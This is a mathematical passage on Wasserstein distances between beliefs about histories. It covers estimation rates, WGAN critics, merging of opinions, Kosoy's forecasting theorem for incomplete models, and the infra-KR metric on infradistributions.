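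The calculation for histories also explains the rates in d dimensions. Repeatedly cutting each cube into 2^d cubes of half the side, starting with the unit cube, gives every point an infinite address with b = 2^d possible symbols at each step. Two points whose addresses first differ at index t lie in a common cube of side 2^(−t), so they are at most √d × 2^(−t) apart. The ordinary distance is therefore at most √d times the distance between addresses with γ = 1/2. Here γ√b is 2^(d/2 − 1), which is below 1 for d = 1, equal to 1 for d = 2 and above 1 for d ≥ 3, where the exponent in the rate is 1/d. Recent proofs still use this method. *Sharp Convergence Rates of Empirical Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Spatio-Temporal Point Processes*, a 2025 paper on measures whose total masses may differ, replaces the space with a tree and applies Kloeckner's formula.

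### When less data is enough

These are worst-case rates, and many problems are easier. Only words that can occur count towards b^k. A gambler with two slot machines has four symbols per step, but if the policy is deterministic, only two are possible after any given past. With γ = 0.9, halving the error then takes 96 times the data instead of about 9,000 times.

If we also know that each history consists of independent tosses of the same coin, we only need to estimate the coin's bias. Using the first toss from each of 2²⁰ histories gives an expected error below 0.0005. By the earlier bound for small errors at every step, the KR distance between the estimated and true beliefs for γ = 0.9 is then below 0.005 on average. If the coin is fair, the empirical measure of the same histories is at least 0.11 from the true belief.

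The value of one policy for one utility function is easy to estimate in any dimension. If the utility lies between 0 and 1, its average over n independent histories has a standard error of at most 1/(2√n). W is much harder to estimate because it takes the largest error over all 1-Lipschitz functions, including those that fit random variation in the sample.

All these results assume independent samples of whole histories, such as separate runs of the same policy in the same environment. An agent that lives through one history has only one sample (n = 1). If the history consists of fair coin tosses and γ = 0.9, the empirical measure is at distance 0.91 from the true distribution. Boissard and Le Gouic also treat the successive states of a Markov chain whose dependence on its starting state fades quickly enough, but this only estimates the long-run distribution of single states. Kosoy's forecasting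 theorem addresses the different problem of learning the rest of a single history from its beginning.

### Computing the distance from samples

For two samples of n points each, the linear programme has n² possible routes, or 100 million for n = 10,000. On a tree, we can evaluate Kloeckner's formula in one pass over the nodes, adding up the differences in mass from the leaves towards the root. Two samples of 10,000 histories, cut off after 44 symbols, have at most 880,000 nodes between them. With γ = 0.9, the cut-off changes W by less than 0.01. The 2018 paper *Optimal Transport: Fast Probabilistic Approximation with Exact Solvers* uses Kloeckner's formula to bound the error from replacing large finite beliefs with random samples.

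Entropic regularisation gives an approximate answer on any finite space. It adds ε times the relative entropy of the plan, with respect to the independent coupling, to the transport cost. The best plan then has the form

π(x,y) = a(x) b(y) exp(−d(x,y)/ε),

and we can find a and b by alternately rescaling them to correct the two marginals. In the dual problem, a soft penalty replaces the constraint on the potentials. The price is a blurred plan. If both beliefs put probability 0.5 at 0 and at 1, the regularised plan with ε = 1 still moves mass an average distance of 0.27, although the true distance is zero. A smaller ε reduces this error but usually requires more rounds of rescaling.

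### Neural networks as test functions

The dual formula suggests another method, training a neural network as the test function. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, train two networks together. The generator turns random noise into images. The critic assigns a number to each image and is trained to maximize the gap between its averages on real and generated images. After every five critic updates, the generator is updated once to reduce the gap.

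The critic has to be 1-Lipschitz, and Arjovsky and colleagues enforce this only roughly, by clipping every weight to the range from −0.01 to 0.01. The clipped critic's Lipschitz constant is unknown, so even the best critic would give W only up to an unknown factor. They call clipping a "clearly terrible" method and invite others to improve on it. A common alternative is the gradient penalty, which penalises the critic when its slope differs from 1 at random points between real and generated images. Another is spectral normalisation, which rescales each layer of the network to limit how much it can stretch distances.

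Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, tested how close a critic trained with the gradient penalty comes to the true distance. They used a linear programme to compute the true distance between two fixed sets of 10,000 small photographs, which was W = 41.21. They then trained critics for 300,000 updates and divided each critic's gap by the largest slope they observed. The resulting estimates were about a tenth of the true distance. This was easier than real training, where the generator keeps changing and the critic gets at most about ten updates at a time. Even in two dimensions, on a mixture of eight Gaussians, the true distance at the end of training was 6.92 times the critic's estimate.

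Even with a better critic, the distance would still have to be estimated from samples. Stanczuk and colleagues drew pairs of samples from the same Gaussian distribution in 20 dimensions, so the true distance was zero. They extrapolated from samples of up to 10,000 points and estimated that it would take over 10²⁰ points to bring the measured distance down to 0.1.

Minimising the distance to small batches can also lead to the wrong belief. Suppose there are only two outcomes, at distance 1 from each other, and one has probability 0.01. If a model gives that outcome probability θ and its frequency in a batch is p̂, the distance between the model and the batch is |p̂ − θ|. The average distance over many batches is smallest when θ is the median of p̂. In a batch of 64, the outcome is absent with probability 0.53, so the median is zero and the model that minimises the average distance never produces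 it. Stanczuk and colleagues cite a theorem by Bellemare and colleagues on this kind of bias.

More accurate estimates did not produce better images either. In *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?*, Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin (2019) replaced the Lipschitz constraint with the transform from the duality proof. This estimated the distance between samples more accurately but did not give the best generator. When Stanczuk and colleagues repeated the comparison on photographs of faces, the more accurate method produced blurry faces. They attribute this to both the small batches and the use of pixel-by-pixel distance between images. Under that pixel-by-pixel distance, a batch of blurred cluster centres was closer to the data, on average, than a batch of real images.

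Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022) ran what appears to be the most recent systematic test, in *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?* They built pairs of beliefs with known distances by starting with a 1-Lipschitz function of the form in McShane's extension formula and moving each outcome along a line on which the function falls with slope 1. This plan is optimal by the optimality criterion, so the average distance it moves outcomes is W. None of the methods they tested computed W accurately in high dimensions, but many gave a useful approximation of the critic's gradient. This helps explain why the generators can still work well, because a generator's update uses only the gradient, which gives the direction in which to move each image, and not the estimated distance.

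Critics remain popular, and *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names them as a main reason for the use of W in machine learning. But *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport* (2026) still considers the methods for imposing the Lipschitz constraint unsatisfactory. This matters most when we need the value of W. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* uses critics to fit simulators of an environment, and requires a nearly optimal critic before each simulator update. The experiments on photographs suggest that such a critic may be hard to get. If we can prove that a critic is 1-Lipschitz, a large gap on fresh samples is good evidence that two beliefs are far apart, but a small gap may only mean that training failed to find a better test function.

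## Can a forecaster converge to a hypothesis that describes only part of the world?

Kosoy's forecasting theorem gives conditions under which forecasts of a single history approach a hypothesis that restricts only some features of the future. The classical results concern hypotheses that assign a probability to every event.

### Merging of opinions

Let Q be the belief that generates an infinite sequence of observations, and let P be the forecaster's belief about that sequence. After each observation, we condition both beliefs on the observations so far. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that the total variation distance between the two conditional beliefs about the whole future tends to zero with Q-probability 1, provided that Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that every event with probability 0 under P also has probability 0 under Q.

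The condition gives Q a density Z with respect to P. Let Zₙ be the expectation of Z under P given the first n observations. The conditional version of Q then has density Z/Zₙ with respect to the conditional version of P, so the total variation between them is

E_P[|Z − Zₙ| given the first n observations] / (2Zₙ).

For any constant c, the numerator is at most |Zₙ − c| plus the conditional expectation of |Z − c|. Both terms tend to |Z − c| by the martingale convergence theorem. Since we can choose c as close to Z as we like, the numerator tends to zero. The denominator tends to 2Z, which is positive with Q-probability 1.

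If P is a mixture that gives Q positive weight, the condition holds. A prior with positive weight on each of countably many beliefs therefore merges with all of them, as Noguchi (2015) notes in *Merging with a set of probability measures*. The condition is also close to necessary. In *Merging and Testing Opinions*, Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) show that if P gives every finite word positive probability and merges with Q, then Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P.

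Many sensible forecasters fail the condition. Suppose Q describes a fair coin and the forecaster P starts with a uniform prior over the coin's bias. After s heads in n tosses, P assigns heads on the next toss probability (s + 1)/(n + 2), which tends to 1/2 if the coin is fair. But the event that the long-run frequency of heads is exactly 1/2 has probability 1 under Q and probability 0 under P, and no finite number of tosses changes either value, so the total variation distance over the whole future stays at 1.

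### Merging over a finite horizon

Kalai and Lehrer (1992) studied a weaker requirement, with infinite games and dynamic economies in mind. Two beliefs merge weakly if, for every fixed k, the total variation distance between their forecasts of the next k symbols tends to zero. Weak merging is enough for a player who discounts future payoffs.

With finitely many symbols, weak merging is equivalent to convergence in the KR distance between beliefs about the future. That distance is a discounted average, over n, of the total variation between beliefs about the next n symbols, so it tends to zero exactly when each of these total variations does. The uniform prior over the coin's bias therefore merges with the fair coin in the KR distance but not in total variation over the whole infinite future.

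In *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (1986), Diaconis and Freedman reached a similar notion from statistics. For independent draws from an unknown distribution, they call a prior consistent if its posterior concentrates on the true distribution, whatever that distribution is. Under continuity assumptions, they prove that a prior is consistent exactly when anyone with a different prior is certain that the two forecasts will merge weakly. In 1988 they and D'Aristotile compared several definitions of weak merging. The natural definitions agree on a compact space but can differ on the whole line. For example, the point masses at n and n + 1/n get arbitrarily close in W as n grows, but some bounded continuous function is 0 at every n and 1 at every n + 1/n for n ≥ 2, so its expectations under the two point masses always differ by 1.

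No forecaster merges weakly with every belief. Given any rule for forecasting zeros and ones, we can build a completely determined sequence that the rule never learns to predict, by always choosing a next symbol to which it gives probability at most 1/2. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (1997) concludes, more pessimistically, that two priors drawn at random, in a very broad sense of "random", have no chance of coming to agree about the next symbol.

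Noguchi characterises the sets of beliefs that a single prior can learn in the weak sense. A conditioning rule sorts all finite histories into finitely many classes, for instance by their last two symbols. A set is learnable exactly when one countable family of conditioning rules works for every belief in the set. This means that, for each belief and any desired accuracy, the family contains a rule such that, after enough symbols, the history's class determines the next symbol's probabilities to within that accuracy. For example, the set of Markov chains of all orders is learnable, although it is uncountable.

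### Hypotheses that leave something open

A learnable set still consists of complete beliefs, which give a probability to every event. Kosoy starts from hypotheses that leave some probabilities unspecified, called incomplete models. An incomplete model is a convex set M of beliefs about the sequence, and it is true if the belief that generates the observations belongs to M. In the main example, the observations are zeros and ones, numbered from 0. M contains every belief under which each odd-numbered observation repeats the one before it. The even-numbered observations can follow any pattern, including one that an adversary chooses after seeing the forecasts.

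An ordinary prior that includes one member of M can fail to learn this rule. Let ν be the belief that even-numbered observations are fair coin tosses and odd-numbered ones repeat them. Let κ be the belief that even-numbered observations are always 0, while each odd-numbered one is 0 with probability 0.9. Give each a prior probability of 1/2, and suppose every observation is 0. The repetition rule then holds, but each pair multiplies the odds in favour of κ by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. After 10 pairs the odds are about 357 to 1, and the forecast probability of a repetition tends to 0.9 instead of 1. This happens because ν gives each even-numbered observation a probability of only 1/2, although the rule leaves those observations open. Adding the belief that every observation is 0 would fix this case, but we could not do the same for every possible sequence of even-numbered observations, because there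 are uncountably many and they cannot all have positive weight.

Incomplete models can also restrict probabilities. With three possible observations, a model might require each to have probability at least 0.1 at every step, whatever came before. Kosoy interprets this as a sensor that returns a uniformly random reading with probability 0.3. Another model might require every coin toss to land heads with probability between a and b, given the earlier tosses. The set of beliefs μ that satisfy this requirement is convex, because the condition aμ(w) ≤ μ(wH) ≤ bμ(w) is linear in μ for each finite sequence of tosses w. Countably many such models, one for each pair of rational numbers a and b, suffice to determine the bias of any coin.

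Stewart and Nielsen prove a merging theorem for sets of beliefs under Jeffrey conditioning, a way of updating on uncertain evidence. Their sets converge to a shared opinion that is as informed as possible. In Kosoy's setting, the set of beliefs may never shrink, because the even-numbered observations can remain unpredictable.

### Rescaling after every observation

After n observations, every sequence that is still possible begins with the same n symbols, so any two beliefs about these sequences are within γⁿ of each other in W. Every forecaster would therefore "converge" to the repetition rule, even one who is always certain that the next pair will break it.

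To avoid this, Kosoy changes the metric after each observation. In the standard case we divide all distances by γⁿ, so that sequences that first differ at the next symbol are again at distance 1. Write Wₙ for the resulting distance between beliefs. For two beliefs that agree with the observed prefix, Wₙ is simply the KR distance between their forecasts of the future. Kosoy points out that the rescaling would be unnecessary if we defined forecasts as beliefs about future observations only. (The paper uses the BL version of the distance. On sequences that share their first n symbols, W exceeds BL by a factor of at most 1.5, so the limits are the same.)

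### Close beliefs can have distant posteriors

Because of the rescaling, a small distance between two beliefs at the start does not guarantee a small distance later. Let w be a word of length k that has probability ε under both μ and ν, and suppose the beliefs differ only in what they predict after w. Write μ_w and ν_w for the beliefs conditioned on w. The first k total variations are zero, and each later one is ε times the corresponding total variation after w, so

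W(μ,ν) = ε γ^k W_k(μ_w,ν_w).

With γ = 1/2, k = 10 and ε = 0.001, the initial distance is at most about one millionth, but if w occurs, the distance can be 1.

This is the worst case. For any two beliefs that give w positive probability,

W_k(μ_w,ν_w) ≤ W(μ,ν) / (μ(w) γ^k).

To prove it, take a function f of the future that is 1-Lipschitz in the rescaled metric, and add a constant so that its expectation under ν_w is zero. Its values then lie between −1 and 1. Let g equal γ^k f on sequences that begin with w and 0 on all others. This g is 1-Lipschitz in the original metric, because sequences inside and outside the cylinder are at least γ^(k−1) apart. The gap between the expectations of g under μ and ν is μ(w) γ^k times the expectation of f under μ_w, and it cannot exceed W(μ,ν).

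If γ ≤ 1/2, we can use a separate f for each word of length k and combine them in one g. The average of W_k(μ_w,ν_w), with w drawn from μ, is then at most W(μ,ν)/γ^k. In the example this bound is about 0.001, so only improbable words cause the extreme discrepancies. But the bound grows by a factor of 1/γ with every observation, so a small initial distance does not by itself make the forecasts merge.

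When there are infinitely many possible observations, the posterior can converge to the wrong distribution even if the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth. Diaconis and Freedman describe an example that Freedman published in 1963. The data come from a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4, and every neighbourhood of that distribution has positive prior probability, but the posterior converges to the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4.

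### Kosoy's theorem

The theorem requires the space of possible observations at each step to be a compact metric space, which may vary from step to step. It also requires a countable collection of incomplete models. For each model M, we need a rule that gives, for every word y of n observations, a set Mₙ(y) of beliefs that remain possible. Kosoy calls the rule a regular upper bound if it satisfies three conditions:

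- each Mₙ(y) is convex;
- if words yⱼ converge to y and beliefs μⱼ in Mₙ(yⱼ) converge to μ, then μ is in Mₙ(y);
- for every μ in M, the belief μ conditioned on the first n observations lies in Mₙ(y) with μ-probability 1.

Under these conditions, there is a forecaster F such that, for every M in the collection and every μ in M,

Wₙ(Fₙ(y), Mₙ(y)) → 0 with μ-probability 1,

where y is the word of the first n observations and the distance to a set is the greatest lower bound of the distances to its members. The same forecaster works for all the models. If several are true at once, it converges to each of them. We can also add all finite intersections to the collection, which keeps it countable, and the forecaster for the larger collection then converges to what the true models jointly allow.

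When there are finitely many possible observations, the smallest regular upper bound consists of the members of M conditioned on y, together with their limits. This set is convex because conditioning a mixture of two beliefs gives a mixture of the conditioned beliefs, and we can obtain any weights by adjusting the original ones.

Including the limits can make a hypothesis useless. Let M contain every belief under which the long-run frequency of heads is certain to be 1/2. Any belief is a limit of members of M, because we can follow it for N tosses, switch to a fair coin, and let N grow. So Mₙ(y) contains every belief consistent with y, and the theorem holds trivially. The theorem can guarantee something about a hypothesis only if the hypothesis restricts what happens within some finite time.

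### Prices that a gambler cannot beat

Kosoy constructs the forecaster by adapting logical induction, a method that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. The forecast μ sets prices in a betting market. A gambler chooses a continuous function β of the whole sequence, pays its expectation E_μ β, and receives β(x), where x is the actual sequence. The net payoff, β(x) − E_μ β, has expectation zero under μ. The gambler's choice of β may depend on μ, but only continuously.

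For any such gambler, some forecast makes a profit impossible. For each forecast μ, the beliefs that put all their mass on the sequences where the gambler's β is largest form a nonempty convex set. The space of beliefs is compact in W, and the map from μ to this set has a closed graph, so the Kakutani–Glicksberg–Fan fixed-point theorem gives a μ that belongs to its own set. Under this forecast, the price of β equals its maximum value, so the gambler can never receive more than the price.

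A single coin toss shows why the bets must be continuous in the price. Suppose a ticket pays 1 on heads and its price is p. If a gambler buys 0.7 − p tickets, selling when this number is negative, then there is no bet at p = 0.7 and so no profit. If the gambler instead buys one ticket when p < 0.7 and sells one otherwise, the gambler can profit at every price, from heads when p is below 0.7 and from tails when it is 0.7 or higher.

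To handle countably many gamblers, Kosoy adds their bets together with decreasing weights and chooses prices that the combined gambler cannot beat. One gambler could still win indefinitely if the others kept losing, so Kosoy scales down each gambler's bets to keep possible losses within a budget. The weights make the total of all possible losses finite, so each gambler's winnings are bounded too. No gambler on the list can therefore make an unlimited profit against the forecaster without risking unlimited debt.

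### Gamblers who bet on a hypothesis

Next, we find gamblers who would profit without limit if the forecast stayed far from a true model. Suppose the forecast is at distance r from Mₙ(y). Since Mₙ(y) is convex, the Hahn–Banach theorem provides a test function whose expectation is higher under every member of Mₙ(y) than under the forecast, by nearly r times the function's norm. In the repetition example, this could be a ticket that pays if the next pair matches. The gambler doesn't need to know which member of M is true, because buying the ticket has positive expected profit under all of them.

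For each tolerance ε, Kosoy defines a gambler who bets only when r > ε. The size of the bet is at most r − ε, and its expected profit is at least ½(r − ε)r under every member of Mₙ(y). The factor of ½ leaves room for the bet to depend continuously on the forecast. Since r > ε, the expected profit is at least a fixed fraction of the amount at risk.

A bet on an infinite sequence may never be fully settled, although the range of its possible values narrows as observations arrive. The gambler therefore places a new bet only when the best and worst possible totals from earlier bets differ by at most 1.

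Suppose M is true. If the total amount at risk were infinite, the expected profit would grow in proportion to it, while random losses would grow more slowly by the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality. The gambler's profit would then be unlimited with probability 1. But the gambler's debt stays bounded with probability 1, so the market prices rule out unlimited profit, and the total amount at risk must be finite. After some time, the old bets are close enough to settled that the gambler can bet whenever r > ε. The sum of the expected profits is also finite, so ½(r − ε)r tends to zero over the times when r > ε, and r cannot keep exceeding ε by any fixed amount. Using one gambler for each model and each of the tolerances 1, 1/2, 1/3, … proves the theorem. There are countably many of these gamblers because there are countably many models.

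*Convergence of opinions* (Vovk, 2023) proves a version of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem along similar lines. For any two forecasters who predict the infinite future, either the observations discredit at least one of them or their forecasts converge in total variation.

### What the forecaster learns about repetitions

For the repetition rule, we can calculate the distance from a forecast to the model. Suppose we have seen an even number of observations, all consistent with the rule. If a future sequence first breaks the rule in pair i, counting the next pair as 0, the nearest sequence that obeys the rule differs from it first at the second member of that pair. The rescaled distance between them is γ^(2i+1). To reach the model, all the mass on sequences that break the rule must move at least this far, and moving each to its nearest neighbour is enough. The distance is therefore

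Σ γ^(2i+1) bᵢ, summed over i ≥ 0,

where bᵢ is the forecast probability that pair i is the first to break the rule.

If this distance is δ, the probability that the rule fails in at least one of the next m pairs is at most δ/γ^(2m−1). For γ = 1/2 and δ = 0.001, the bound is 0.002 for one pair, 0.032 for three pairs and 0.512 for five, and it exceeds 1 for six. Since δ tends to zero as observations accumulate, the forecast probability of a failure tends to zero for any fixed m.

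Convergence to the model guarantees reliable forecasts only over a window that moves forward with the observations, not over the whole future. Suppose that after n observations, a forecaster predicts that the rule will hold for the next n observations and that fair coin tosses will follow. The distance from this forecast to the model is at most γⁿ, so the forecasts converge to the model. But the forecaster is always certain that the rule will eventually fail, and the total variation distance between the forecast and every member of the model is always 1. By contrast, a Bayesian forecaster who comes close to the truth in total variation makes reliable forecasts at every horizon.

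The window can also grow with the number of observations. Kosoy's theorem holds for any sequence of metrics that give the same convergent sequences, so we can use the discount factor γₙ = 1 − 1/n after n observations. The total variation over the next n symbols is then less than e ≈ 2.72 times the distance. Once n is large enough, the resulting forecaster makes reliable predictions about the next n symbols, though still not about the entire future.

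If only the next observation matters, the repetition example is a case of "sleeping experts", the online-learning term for experts that make predictions only at certain times. Kosoy's theorem also covers longer forecasts and models that restrict only some properties of the next observation.

### Computation and speed

The forecaster depends on the metrics, the collection of models and, in general, the regular upper bounds. We have to fix all of these in advance, including how quickly the window grows. Kosoy also sets aside how much computation the forecaster needs. The proof uses fixed-point and selection theorems, which show that suitable prices exist but don't give an efficient way to find them. Kosoy notes that a forecaster always needs more computation than any of the hypotheses it uses.

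The theorem gives no rate of convergence either. Since the sum of expected profits is finite, the distance exceeds 2ε only finitely many times on almost every sequence that a true model generates, but the proof does not bound how many times this happens or how late.

No single rate could hold for all the models in every countable collection. One such collection contains the repetition rule and, for each odd N, a model in which the rule holds for the first N observations and the next one is a fair coin toss. After N observations that obey the rule, let p be the forecast probability that the next one breaks it. The forecast is at least p away from the repetition rule and at least |p − 1/2| away from the other model, so its distance from one of the two is at least 1/4. Because this is true for every odd N, however large, a rate would have to depend on the model, much as the speed of Bayesian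 learning depends on a hypothesis's prior probability.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, a later paper on related hypotheses, gives explicit bounds on the reward an agent loses while learning which credal sets describe its slot machines, for certain classes of hypotheses. These bounds do not give a rate at which a forecast approaches an incomplete model.

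## How is the distance extended to sets of beliefs in infra-Bayesianism?

Kosoy's forecasting theorem only needs the distance from a single forecast to a set of beliefs. If two hypotheses are both credal sets and we want to know how far apart they are, we need a distance between sets. The usual choice is the Hausdorff distance, the smallest r such that every member of each set lies within r of some member of the other. Write W(μ,B) for the KR distance from a belief μ to the nearest member of a credal set B. Then

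H(A,B) = the larger of max over μ in A of W(μ,B) and max over ν in B of W(ν,A).

On a compact space the nearest and farthest members exist, because credal sets are compact and W is continuous.

For example, suppose an urn holds 100 balls, each red or black. One observer knows that at most 25 are red, and another knows only that at most 50 are. Drawing red is outcome 0, drawing black is outcome 1, and the two outcomes are at distance 1. The first observer's credal set A contains the beliefs with P(0) in [0, 1/4], and the second observer's set B contains those with P(0) in [0, 1/2]. With these two outcomes, W between two beliefs is the absolute difference between their values of P(0). Every member of A also belongs to B, so the first maximum is 0. The member of B farthest from A has P(0) = 1/2 and is 1/4 away from the nearest member of A, so the second maximum is 1/4 and H(A,B) = 1/4.

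### The largest gap between worst-case expectations

For a single belief, duality turned the transport cost into a gap between expectations. Credal sets have a similar formula. Write E_A f for the worst-case expectation of f, meaning the minimum of E_μ f over the members μ of A. For credal sets on a compact space,

H(A,B) = max over 1-Lipschitz f of |E_A f − E_B f|.

In the urn example, let f be a ticket that pays 1 on black. Its worst-case expectation is 3/4 for the first observer and 1/2 for the second, a gap of 1/4. A ticket that pays 1 on red has a worst-case expectation of 0 for both observers, since both allow for an urn with no red balls.

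To show that no gap exceeds H(A,B), choose a member ν of B that attains E_B f. Some member μ of A is within H(A,B) of ν, so

E_A f ≤ E_μ f ≤ E_ν f + H(A,B) = E_B f + H(A,B).

The same argument works with A and B exchanged.

For the other direction, let μ be a member of A, and let r be its distance from B. For each ν in B, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem gives a 1-Lipschitz f with E_ν f − E_μ f ≥ r, but this f may depend on ν. We need one function that works for every ν. The minimax theorem provides it, because B is compact and convex, the 1-Lipschitz functions that vanish at a fixed point are too, and the gap is linear and continuous in both ν and f. With this function,

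E_B f ≥ E_μ f + r ≥ E_A f + r.

Applying this to the member of A farthest from B, and then exchanging the sets, proves the formula.

The proof also shows that the largest distance from a member of A to B equals the largest value of E_B f − E_A f. So if A is nearly contained in B, its worst cases can't be much worse than B's, but they can be much better.

Convexity is necessary. Suppose one set contains only the belief that is certain of red and the belief that is certain of black, and a second set contains all mixtures of the two. Every function has the same worst-case expectation over both sets, because expectation is linear in the belief and so reaches its minimum over the mixtures at one of the two certain beliefs. But the even mixture is 1/2 away from each certain belief, so the Hausdorff distance between the sets is 1/2. An agent that cares only about worst-case expectations can't distinguish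 the two sets, so it loses nothing by replacing a set of beliefs with the smallest credal set that contains it.

The earlier bound on small errors at every step also applies to credal sets. Suppose one hypothesis allows the left slot machine to pay with any probability between 0.3 and 0.5, which may change from play to play, and another allows probabilities up to 0.51. The hypotheses agree about the right machine. For any belief that the second hypothesis allows, reducing every probability above 0.5 to 0.5 gives a belief that the first allows. The change at each step is at most 0.01, so for γ = 0.9 the credal sets are within about 0.092 of each other under every policy. If the utility is a discounted sum of rewards between 0 and 1, the worst-case values differ by at most 0.092. The three-bracket argument for single environments also applies, so a policy with the best worst-case value under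 one hypothesis falls short of the best worst-case value under the other by at most about 0.18.

### Why updating leads beyond credal sets

Infra-Bayesian agents keep track of the payoff from the possibilities that an observation rules out. Applying Bayes' rule alone to each member of a credal set can make an agent abandon, after an expected observation, the plan it preferred beforehand. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the update rule in a form suited to computation. Each hypothesis is again a set of pairs (m,b) of a measure and a guaranteed payoff. After an observation, we delete the part of m that the observation excludes and add the expected payoff of that part to b. We then shift and rescale all the pairs so that a payoff of 0 everywhere has worst-case value 0 and a payoff of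 1 everywhere has worst-case value 1.

Suppose a credal set contains μ, ν and their mixtures, where μ gives the observation probability 0.5 and ν gives it 0.9. The agent would have received a payoff of 1 if the observation had not occurred. Deleting the outcomes without the observation leaves μ with mass 0.5 and b = 0.5, and ν with mass 0.9 and b = 0.1. To rescale, we subtract 0.1 from both values of b and divide everything by 0.9. The pair from ν then has mass 1 and b = 0, while the pair from μ has mass 0.556 and b = 0.444. If ν gives an expected payoff of 0.6 after the observation, then μ lowers the worst case only if its expected payoff is below 0.28. The belief that made the observation less likely therefore has less influence, although the agent never assigned probabilities to μ and ν.

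The result is no longer a credal set, because one of its measures has mass below 1. It is an infradistribution. In the version of the theory that allows payoffs of any sign, an infradistribution is a closed convex set Φ of pairs (m,b), where m and b are never negative. If it contains a pair, it also contains every pair with the same m and a larger b. Its worst-case values satisfy the normalization above, and its measures lie in a compact set. (On a compact space, the last condition only requires a bound on their mass.) Write

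Φ(f) = min over (m,b) in Φ of ∫ f dm + b.

This functional is concave, never decreases when f increases, and determines the set Φ. A credal set corresponds to the special case where every pair consists of a belief from the set and some b ≥ 0.

### The infra-KR metric

For a credal set, doubling a payoff function doubles its worst-case expectation. This fails for general infradistributions because the guaranteed payoff b does not double. We therefore can't restrict attention to small test functions, as we could for beliefs. The infra-KR metric includes functions of every size and divides each gap by the size of the function:

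d(Φ,Ψ) = sup over Lipschitz f of |Φ(f) − Ψ(f)| / s(f),

where s(f) is the largest of 1, Lip(f) and max |f|. For two beliefs, this is the version of the KR distance that we called FM. On histories it is therefore W.

A space with one outcome shows why large functions matter. A payoff function on this space is a single number x. Let Φ(x) = x and Φₙ(x) = min(x, 2x + n), which corresponds to adding a pair with mass 2 and b = n, along with its mixtures with the pairs already there. For n ≥ 1, the two functionals agree whenever x is between −1 and 1. They differ when x < −n, and the ratio of the gap to |x| approaches 1 as x falls. So d(Φₙ, Φ) = 1 for every n. But for any fixed x, the two values agree once n is large enough. Infradistributions can therefore converge on each payoff function separately without converging in the infra-KR metric.

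The metric also has a description in terms of sets. Let the distance between two pairs be ‖m − m′‖ + |b − b′|, where the norm is the FM version of the KR norm, and let r be the resulting Hausdorff distance between Φ and Ψ. The original theorem states that

r ≤ d(Φ,Ψ) ≤ 2r.

To prove an upper bound, choose a pair (m,b) in Φ that attains Φ(f), and a pair (m′,b′) in Ψ within r of it. Then

Ψ(f) ≤ ∫ f dm′ + b′ ≤ Φ(f) + s(f)‖m − m′‖ + |b − b′| ≤ Φ(f) + s(f)·r.

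Swapping Φ and Ψ gives d(Φ,Ψ) ≤ r, so the factor of 2 is not needed. The original proof has this factor because it lets b change by up to r on top of the other changes, although the distance between pairs already limits the total.

For the lower bound, suppose a pair (m,b) in Φ is at distance r from Ψ. The distance from this pair to another pair (m′,b′) is the largest value of

∫ f d(m′ − m) + c(b′ − b)

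over numbers c between −1 and 1 and 1-Lipschitz functions f with values between −1 and 1. As before, we want one choice of f and c that works for every pair in Ψ. On a compact space the minimax theorem again gives one, with

∫ f dm′ + cb′ ≥ ∫ f dm + cb + r for every (m′,b′) in Ψ.

The number c can't be negative, since Ψ contains pairs with arbitrarily large b′. If c is positive, dividing by c shows that Ψ(f/c) is at least Φ(f/c) + r/c. The size s(f/c) is at most 1/c, so the ratio in the definition of d is at least r. If c = 0, we use larger and larger multiples of f, so the fixed number b contributes less and less to the ratio. The original proof covers all complete separable spaces and instead uses the Hahn–Banach theorem to separate two convex sets of functions and values.

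This description makes the metric easier to use, because we can check convergence either on worst-case values or on the sets themselves.

### Limits of infradistributions

The space of infradistributions is complete, meaning that every Cauchy sequence converges to an infradistribution. The non-negative measures on a complete separable space are complete under the FM distance, so the space of pairs (m,b) is too, and the closed sets of a complete space are complete under the Hausdorff distance. The limit must also satisfy the other conditions, such as convexity. If (m,b) and (m′,b′) belong to the limit, we can approximate each by pairs from the sets in the sequence. Mixtures of those pairs belong to the same sets and converge to the mixture of (m,b) and (m′,b′), so the limit is convex. The counterexamples to completeness for signed measures don't apply because they need positive and negative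 masses that grow without bound.

Changing the metric on outcomes can change the infra-KR distances but not which sequences converge, as long as the new metric is complete and gives the same convergent sequences of outcomes. For credal sets on a compact space, this follows from the finite-list argument for single beliefs. If two functions differ by at most ε everywhere, their worst-case expectations also differ by at most ε. A bound on the differences for a finite list of test functions therefore gives a bound for all the others. So H(Aₙ,A) tends to zero exactly when E_Aₙ f tends to E_A f for every continuous f, a condition that doesn't depend on the metric. The one-outcome example shows that general infradistributions need a different proof, in which we cut each set at some height b. The part below the cut is compact, and Hausdorff convergence of compact sets depends only on which sequences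 of points converge. Above a high enough cut, only the measures matter, and these also lie in a compact set.

When does every sequence from a collection of infradistributions have a convergent subsequence? Three conditions are necessary and sufficient:

- The masses of all the measures have a common bound.
- For any ε > 0, one compact set of outcomes contains all but ε of the mass of every measure.
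- For any ε > 0, there is a height such that deleting all pairs with b above it, and then restoring the pairs that lie directly above the remaining ones, moves no infradistribution in the collection by more than ε.

The sequence Φₙ satisfies the first two conditions but not the third. Suppose we delete all pairs with b above some height h. If n is larger than h, the pair with mass 2 and b = n disappears, but its mixtures with b at most h remain, and their masses are at most 1 + h/n. The deletion therefore moves Φₙ by 1 − h/n. This tends to 1 as n grows, so no single height works for the whole sequence. No subsequence converges, because the only possible limit is Φ, which is at distance 1 from every Φₙ.

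On a compact space, credal sets satisfy all three. Their measures have mass 1, the whole space serves as the compact set, and the sets need no guaranteed payoff above 0. Limits of credal sets are also credal sets, so the credal sets form a compact space under H, just as single beliefs do under W.

### Choosing a policy

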